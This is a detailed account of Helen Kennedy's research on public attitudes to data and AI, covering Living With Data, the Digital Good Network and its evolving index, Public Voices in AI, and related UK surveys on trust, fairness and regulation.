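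Survey answers vary a lot on whether data is good for society. In the 2024 tracker, 44% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society. In a new annual survey by DSIT (2026), 64% agreed and only 8% disagreed. That survey had about 30,700 respondents from randomly chosen addresses, a much better sample than an online panel of volunteers. In the same survey, 77% were comfortable with businesses using the data they collect to make better decisions and deliver services, though only 54% were comfortable with businesses looking for patterns and trends in their data. These results are more positive than Kennedy's, but they do not prove that opinion has improved since 2020, because the samples and the wording differ (Living With Data asked whether data *can* be good for society).

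The evidence on knowledge is mixed. In the 2022 wave of the UK government's tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, trust in big technology companies fell particularly among people who knew most about technology and felt most positive about it, which supports Taylor and colleagues. But in 2024 graduates were more likely than others to think that data benefits society. About 200 people who barely used digital technology, interviewed by telephone, trusted every type of organisation less than the online sample did.

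The sharpest contrast is in attitudes to official statistics, which improved with education and understanding in a 2023 survey, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Among people with degrees, 93% trusted the ONS, compared with 68% of those with no qualifications. Education is not the same as awareness of data uses. Still, the effect of knowledge may depend on what people learn. They might learn that the ONS works independently of ministers, or that a technology company sells data. Taylor and colleagues give a similar explanation.

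### Differences between groups

Age made the largest difference to attitudes in the Living With Data survey. The Critical class included 27% of people aged 18 to 24 and 44% of those aged 55 to 64. The youngest were the most likely to be Disbelievers, at 26%, compared with 9% of people over 55. The article's discussion reverses this pattern for Disbelievers, but its table is clear. LGBTQ+ respondents were more likely than heterosexual respondents to be Aware (34% compared with 23%), but no more likely to be Critical. Disabled and non-disabled people barely differed in their general attitudes.

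Demographic groups differed little in their general attitudes, but differences appeared when the researchers asked about particular organisations and uses. Disabled people were more positive than others about sharing health data. LGBTQ+ people trusted health organisations less than heterosexual cisgender people did. White respondents trusted the police's uses of data more than Black, Asian and other minority respondents did, and older people trusted their GP more than the youngest did.

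Black respondents were about twice as likely as White British respondents to be in the Agree class, but they had less trust in the police. The first finding could suggest that they were relaxed about data, while the second suggests otherwise. Neither reading is secure, because only about 6% of the sample was Black, but the contrast is a good argument for asking about specific cases.

Kennedy interprets such figures carefully. In *Towards an equitable digital society*, a 2024 interview with Academia Europaea, she said that disability, race or age shapes a person's experiences, which shape their views, but that she was not suggesting that belonging to a group directly determines what someone thinks. Because experiences differ, there is no single public opinion for a government to look up, and she told policymakers to consult different groups regularly.

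Respondents from better-off groups worried that data uses would harm disadvantaged people as well as themselves, and the team could ask why in the interviews.

### Fairness and equity

The team spoke to 112 people in interviews and focus groups, by video call or telephone because of the pandemic. They recruited for variety, and 85% of participants belonged to at least one disadvantaged group, with women counted as one such group, while 46% belonged to two or more. Each session began with general questions about personal data. The researchers then showed participants drawings of two or three of the six systems, explained how the systems worked and asked open questions, such as what participants thought of them.

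In *How people connect fairness and equity when they talk about data uses* (2024), Kennedy, Ditchfield and Oman used these conversations to answer academic critics who say that fairness is the wrong aim for people trying to prevent harm from data. These critics argue that the word leaves out the power relations that cause the harm, or is so vague that anyone can make it mean what they like. Some, including Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, prefer equity, which takes account of people's unequal starting points. An online identity check that asks everyone the same questions treats them alike, but it isn't equitable if people without a computer at home find it much harder to pass.

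Participants did not separate the two ideas in this way. When they discussed whether a data use was fair, they also talked about who would lose out. Kennedy and her colleagues concluded that it matters who gets to define fairness, and that people can talk about it politically without using the critics' vocabulary. They suggested calling this concern for others "everyday data solidarity".

*What ifs* (Ditchfield, Oman and colleagues, 2024) quoted people from the same sessions. The DWP's Dynamic Trust Hub explored checking when someone logged in and how they typed. Tahira, a charity worker, thought people with three jobs who logged in between shifts would face extra checks because their hours were irregular. Huso, a teacher, said many people in her community only had computers at the library, where anyone could see the screen. Kerry and her partner had about seven degrees between them but still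 spent an evening struggling with the government's login system. She was furious to think of a single mother having to do the same to get money for food.

These comments are about equity, even if the speakers don't use that word. They are a weaker answer to the critics' point about power, because someone can notice that a form is cruel without asking who designed it or why. But a few participants did ask such questions. Ellis, a data analyst, worried about what the BBC's Own It app would treat as risky behaviour in a child, given that some countries do not allow LGBTQ+ content, and wanted to know "who's making the decisions of what's okay and what's not".

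So the study is good evidence against the view that the public's idea of fairness is empty. It doesn't show that organisations mean the same thing when they promise to be fair, which was a large part of the critics' concern. The recruitment may also have influenced the result, because participants chosen for their experience of disadvantage are likely to bring it up.

In 2020 the team had said that people without information about data uses often imagine the worst. In the same conversations, Ditchfield and colleagues found that participants imagined bad outcomes even when they had the information, a finding that bears on the deficit model. Louisa knew that data from Own It would be anonymous and that the BBC might share it with university researchers, but she still asked what would happen if someone used the research to target children. Her question was reasonable, and the explanation had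 given her something specific to be suspicious of.

### Advice to public bodies

Kennedy's advice changed as the results came in. In 2020 the review recommended clear communication, transparency, real dialogue with the public, and better practice by government and industry. That spring she applied these recommendations to the contact-tracing app that NHSX, the health service's digital unit, was planning. She said the app should be optional and have privacy built in, and that people would not trust such systems until their makers acknowledged inequality.

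By the final report, published in 2022, Kennedy was arguing that good communication would not be enough. She said public bodies should change how they use data to remove harms and serve the public interest, and should stop some uses altogether, such as those that deepen inequalities. They should also look for alternatives to commercial suppliers, though she admitted that a few companies dominate the market worldwide and would be hard to replace. Participants were particularly concerned about the role of Amazon and Palantir in the NHS Covid-19 Data Store. Kennedy also wanted public bodies to consult people case by case, especially those harmed by data uses. She later made a similar argument about AI in the project Public Voices in AI.

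Some organisations have used the research, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. *Who Cares What the Public Think* (2022), the institute's briefing for policymakers, cited the 2020 review as evidence that fairer data practices require regulation, and repeated the advice to look beyond headline findings. Aidan Peppin of the institute said that Living With Data had informed its call for public participation in the UK's future data regulation. The institute is part of the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the project, so it was likely to notice the work.

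The ONS, a more independent user of the review, draws on it in a summary of public attitudes to data to say that people care more about who controls their data than about what type of data it is, and that many will not share it without an absolute guarantee of privacy and security. The ONS attributes the first point to "the people who took part", although the review had no participants of its own.

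Both cases concern what public bodies and their advisers write about attitudes. A change to one of the six systems would be better evidence of influence, but the university mentioned no such change when it announced the final report.

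## The Digital Good Network, Public Voices in AI and her present role, 2022 to 2026

By the end of Living With Data, Kennedy was telling public bodies to change some of their uses of data and stop others. Her next project, the Digital Good Network, is about what people should want from digital technology. The network uses "digital good" to mean what digital technologies would do in a good society, and its members treat the idea as contested. It began in November 2022 and runs until 2027.

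The Digital Good Network's main funder is the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which pays for much of the UK's social science. Published accounts put the total at about £5 million but divide it differently. Fundit's *Digital Good Network* lists £4 million from the council and £1 million from collaborating organisations. UKRI, the council's parent body, lists £3.2 million and £1.8 million, and counts the partners' time and expertise as well as their money. British research councils normally pay 80% of a university project's full cost, and 80% of £4 million is £3.2 million. UKRI includes the University of Sheffield among the partners, so it probably counts the other £0.8 million as the university's contribution.

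The network's partners outside universities include the BBC, Birmingham Museums Trust and the venture capital firm Zinc VC. When the University of Sheffield announced the network, its associate director, Ros Williams, said the team would redistribute around half of the £4 million through research grants, internships, fellowships and training. Kennedy had done something similar on a much smaller scale with the Digital Society Network. A post on the LSE blog site (2023) announced a free summer school for PhD students and a fund for small pilot projects.

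The network's three themes are equity, sustainability and resilience. It uses "resilience" to mean collective wellbeing as well as coping with crises. It has funded research on what the digital good means to children in deprived parts of the UK, to queer communities online and to Indigenous communities in Brazil. Another project, on what a good digital welfare state would look like, is close to Kennedy's earlier research with the DWP.

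### The case for studying the good

At the launch, Kennedy explained that researchers had paid more attention to digital harms than to the digital good, which she thought understandable because technologies can be harmful. But she said that achieving good outcomes also requires working out what they should be. She quoted Ruha Benjamin, the sociologist behind the idea of informed refusal, who urges people to "imagine and craft the worlds you cannot live without" while they dismantle the ones they cannot live within.

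The obvious objection is that "good" can mean almost anything. Kennedy and 11 other members of the network's management team responded to it in a 2024 discussion paper for the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About a Good Digital Society?*, by Hale, Jones and colleagues, accepts much of the objection. Many "for good" initiatives never define the word. British policymakers thought their algorithm for setting exam results during the pandemic was good, but it disadvantaged children from state schools. Organisations can also call a technology good while it does harm, which the paper calls "goodness-washing". Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher, had complained in *Nature* that "good" and "fair" are broad enough to fit any AI system. Other critics prefer to aim for justice or equity.

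Hale and colleagues replied that some scholars make the same complaint about "justice" and "equity". They also argued that ordinary people can use "good" to express concern about injustice, citing the Living With Data interviews, in which people talked about fairness and inequality together. This evidence is indirect, since the study was about fairness. Their more practical argument came from Susan Halford, a sociologist who advises the network, who said the digital good has "convening power" because powerful policymakers and technology companies will discuss it alongside community groups. The team added that social scientists who study only harms may find that other people shape the digital future without them.

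Halford is probably right about who will join the discussion. But a company can readily join because the word "good" commits it to nothing, which was the critics' complaint. So a lot depends on who defines the word. Charlton McIlwain, who wrote a history of Black people and the internet, addressed this question in a keynote lecture to the network in January 2024. He compared doing good *for* people, where experts impose their own idea of it, with doing good *with* them as allies. He thought it better still to do good *by* them, which means handing over control of both the resources and the definition. Lexi Webster, who led the project on queer communities, suggested adding doing good *as* a community.

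Hale and colleagues adopted both McIlwain's "by" and Webster's "as". This answers the charge of goodness-washing better than convening power does, because an organisation could no longer certify its own technology as good. It does not settle disagreements between affected communities. The team accepted that a settled definition may never exist, and borrowed the saying that the journey matters more than the destination from campaigners for web accessibility, Kennedy's old field.

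Kennedy was blunter in her November 2024 interview with Academia Europaea, where she warned of goodness-washing and pointed out that some groups benefit from technologies that harm others. Asked how she would balance the benefits of big data against individual privacy, she answered that individuals and privacy were the wrong focus, and that the question should be what datafication does to communities and societies. She said that if a use of big data serves only a privileged few, the people responsible should pause it.

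She ended by saying that "we should be prepared to pause or abolish tech deployments" that conflict with "our values and principles", provided that "our" includes everyone. Because it allows for rejecting a technology, her version of the digital good is harder to dismiss as public relations. But she did not name a technology that should be paused or abolished, or say who should have the power to stop one. Her network assumes that people disagree about what is good, so one group may want to abolish a technology that another depends on.

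### What became of the Digital Good Index

At the launch, the network promised a Digital Good Index for evaluating new technologies. UKRI expected companies and policymakers to use it, and suggested it could help gauge the success of the Online Safety Bill, which was then before Parliament. The university said the index would not be a simplistic checklist.

In 2024 the team was still deciding what form the index should take. Hale and colleagues thought it might be a set of principles, virtues or values, but they did not want to add to the glut of guidelines for ethical technology, which already left people unsure which to follow. They also recommended listening to diverse users, paying attention to context and working from general principles. The last two are hard to combine, because a general principle is less able to settle a judgement that depends heavily on context. They called this a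 major challenge.

The network discussed a draft at its summit in March 2025, held at the BBC's Quay House in Salford according to Lancaster University's *Digital Good Network Summit*. That June it published a working paper, *Evaluating the societal outcomes of digital technologies* (Tinsman, Neff and colleagues, 2025), with Kennedy among the 12 authors. The paper draws "building blocks" of a good digital society from the network's research and turns them into "reflexive questions". Designers, policymakers or community groups are meant to ask themselves these questions about a particular technology, and to involve people it affects who are seldom heard. The authors planned to spend the next two years testing and revising the questions with anyone interested.

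In early 2026 the team was still designing, testing and changing the index with partner organisations. The Digital Good Network's *Placement opportunity for ESRC-funded students* (2026), which describes the index as "a set of tools", offered a PhD student three months' work trying out the design process with one partner and interviewing the people who would use that partner's technology. For a second placement, the network wanted a student to examine guidance already considered successful and find out how people had measured its success.

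An index usually produces a score that lets people compare things, but by 2026 the network had something closer to a guided discussion. This suits its view that what counts as good depends on the people and the place. However, an organisation that wants a flattering answer can give itself one unless it actually involves the people affected. A set of questions is also poorly suited to judging whether a law has worked, which was one of the original hopes for the index.

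The network still runs training and events. Horizon CDT's *CDT Students Attend the 2025 Digital Good Network Summer School* (2025) reports on that year's residential course in Sheffield. In October 2026 the University of Sheffield's *Making Your Digital Technologies Work For People, Society and the Planet* offered an interactive workshop on building and using technologies with good outcomes. The network will finish with a two-day conference in Sheffield in June 2027, where Benjamin will give the keynote. The call for papers, the University of Sheffield's *Conference*, invites proposals on goodness-washing, so the network still regards the objection as open.

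### Public Voices in AI

From April 2024 to March 2025 Kennedy also led Public Voices in AI, a project of about £1 million that her network coordinated. "Public voices" means the views and experiences of members of the public, used as evidence in decisions about AI. Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, and BRAID, a programme of the Arts and Humanities Research Council, funded the project. The partners were the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), University College London and the company Elgon Social Research. Reema Patel, who runs Elgon, also leads on policy for the Digital Good Network.

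The team held an open call for research with particular communities. According to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*, community-run organisations were key to reaching people whom AI harms or tends to leave out. The project also had a People's Advisory Panel of six members of the public. Connected by Data, which ran the panel, reports in its own *Public Voices in AI* that the members met the researchers six times on Zoom. They discussed which uses of AI the project's survey should cover and which communities the proposed research had missed. In November 2024 they also advised civil servants who were planning a new digital centre of government.

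All six panel members had taken part in public engagement on AI before, which made them useful advisers but hardly typical of the public. After a year of discussing the subject, they wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that they had become certain that people's lived experience must guide how AI is built and used.

### The review of 320 pieces of evidence

Susan Oman, who had worked with Kennedy on Living With Data, reviewed existing research on public attitudes to AI with Sara Cannizzaro, the project's postdoctoral researcher. They collected 320 pieces of evidence. For each, they recorded who did the research, why and how they did it, who funded it, who the participants were, and what they said about which kind of AI.

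Oman wrote in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* that researchers who were positive about AI found a positive public, while critics of AI were more likely to find a worried one. Oman concluded that researchers' motives and methods affect what they find. In their 2020 review, Kennedy and Oman had given a similar warning about research on data.

Oman's explanation is plausible, because researchers choose the questions and the people to ask. Researchers may also become critical because they spend years interviewing worried people. Oman's account gives no figures for how strong the pattern is. If it is strong, it applies to Kennedy's own research too, since her team was critical of data uses and found that the public was mostly critical.

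The reviewers also found a lot of what Oman calls "inclusion washing", in which researchers single out a group in a way that makes it appear to accept a technology. Her example is a finding that Black women support using AI to diagnose breast cancer. The researchers had approached only Black women and worded their questions in a way that favoured that answer. Oman pointed to other research suggesting that Black women suffer most from misdiagnosis. A health service that relied on the finding might buy a system in the name of patients who do not want it.

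Another of her examples recalls the deficit model. One study reported that men and people who felt competent with technology were more comfortable with AI. Oman worried that a policymaker would read this as a reason to teach people more about technology, without asking why the others were uncomfortable.

Oman presented the review in Parliament on 26 March 2025. The project also published practical materials, which Responsible AI UK lists in *Public Voices in AI*. They include a collection of past public engagement projects, slides for starting a conversation about AI, and a framework that arranges ways of involving people by how much power each gives them. The framework draws on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which has manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top.

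### The national survey

The project included a large survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, the second in a series. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that the researchers invited 5,650 people from a randomly recruited panel and that 3,513 (62%) answered in October and November 2024. They included extra people with low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds. They asked about eight specific uses of AI because opinions about AI in general reveal little about opinions of any one use.

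Few people had heard of some of the uses that could affect them most. While 93% had heard of driverless cars, only 18% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Concern about that use had risen from 44% in the previous survey, in 2022/23, to 59%. Of the six uses included in both surveys, people saw more benefit than cause for concern in five in the earlier survey, but in only three in the later one.

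Police use of facial recognition worried 39% of the public, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Kennedy's team had also found differences between groups in Living With Data once they asked about particular organisations.

In the headline result, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) adds that 88% thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Half of the public did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values.

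The sample is much better than the one in Kennedy's 2020 survey. The question about comfort is less informative, because people can welcome "laws and regulation" without agreeing on any particular law. Oman's finding about researchers' leanings is also relevant. Octavia Field Reid of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a member of the project team, used the results to criticise the government for failing to legislate. Kennedy did not make this criticism in the announcement.

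### Let's Talk AI

Oman led a follow-on campaign, Let's Talk AI, which put comics about AI on Sheffield bus shelters in March and April 2026, according to Sheffield Digital's *Talking AI*. The comics were webtoons, which people read by scrolling down a phone screen. Oman's team spent six months on research and community workshops, and based the characters and stories on what residents told them. The first three stories were about AI in the media, in everyday life and in schools. Margaret Colling, a retired librarian who had served on a people's panel on AI, came up with the idea of using bus stops.

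Oman told the University of Sheffield that she wanted the awareness campaign to encourage "healthy discussions and informed usage", and she did not promise that it would make people trust AI more. This seems to distinguish the campaign from the deficit model, which it might otherwise resemble. She and Colling both called for a national version.

Oman also built on the evidence review in July 2026, when she and colleagues from other organisations proposed a "citizens' track" to give the public a regular part in the United Nations' talks on governing AI. To support this, they published a collection of more than 80 examples of public participation, which the University of Sheffield describes in *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

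### Kennedy's own statements on AI

Kennedy has said less about AI in public than her colleagues have. She told Academia Europaea that something new is always provoking "wild optimism, or fear and alarm". In her time it had been the web, social media and big data, and now it was AI. She thought each brought quite similar possibilities and problems, which concerned who benefits from the technology and who has power over it.

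She came closest to the debate about AI safety in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Professor Helen Kennedy FAcSS*, where she mentioned the "fears about existential risk" caused by current developments in technology. These are fears that a technology could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. She said social scientists should be part of that conversation, partly because "risks are being lived here and now by already disadvantaged groups". She did not say whether she thought the fears were justified. Her comments on pausing and abolishing deployments were about digital technology generally, and she did not tie them to a particular law or to the training of AI models.

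### Honours and present post

The Academy of Social Sciences made Kennedy a fellow in autumn 2022. She said this validated her kind of work, which she described as listening to people, connecting their voices to policy, recognising inequality and taking the digital seriously. Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected her to its film, media and visual studies section in 2023. She is also a Fellow of the British Academy (FBA). The British Academy elects fellows each July, and she is already listed as FBA in a 2024 Academia Europaea interview, so she was elected by July 2024.

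Kennedy is now Professor of Digital Society in Sheffield's School of Sociological Studies, Politics and International Relations. As director of the Digital Good Network, she belongs to the four-person group that meets weekly to develop the index. According to her University of Sheffield profile, she has ten PhD students, whose subjects include algorithmic bias and rural influencers in China, and cannot currently take on more. She sits on a DWP group that advises the department on its analytical methods, and she continues to work with the BBC's research and development department on what people think of its uses of their data.
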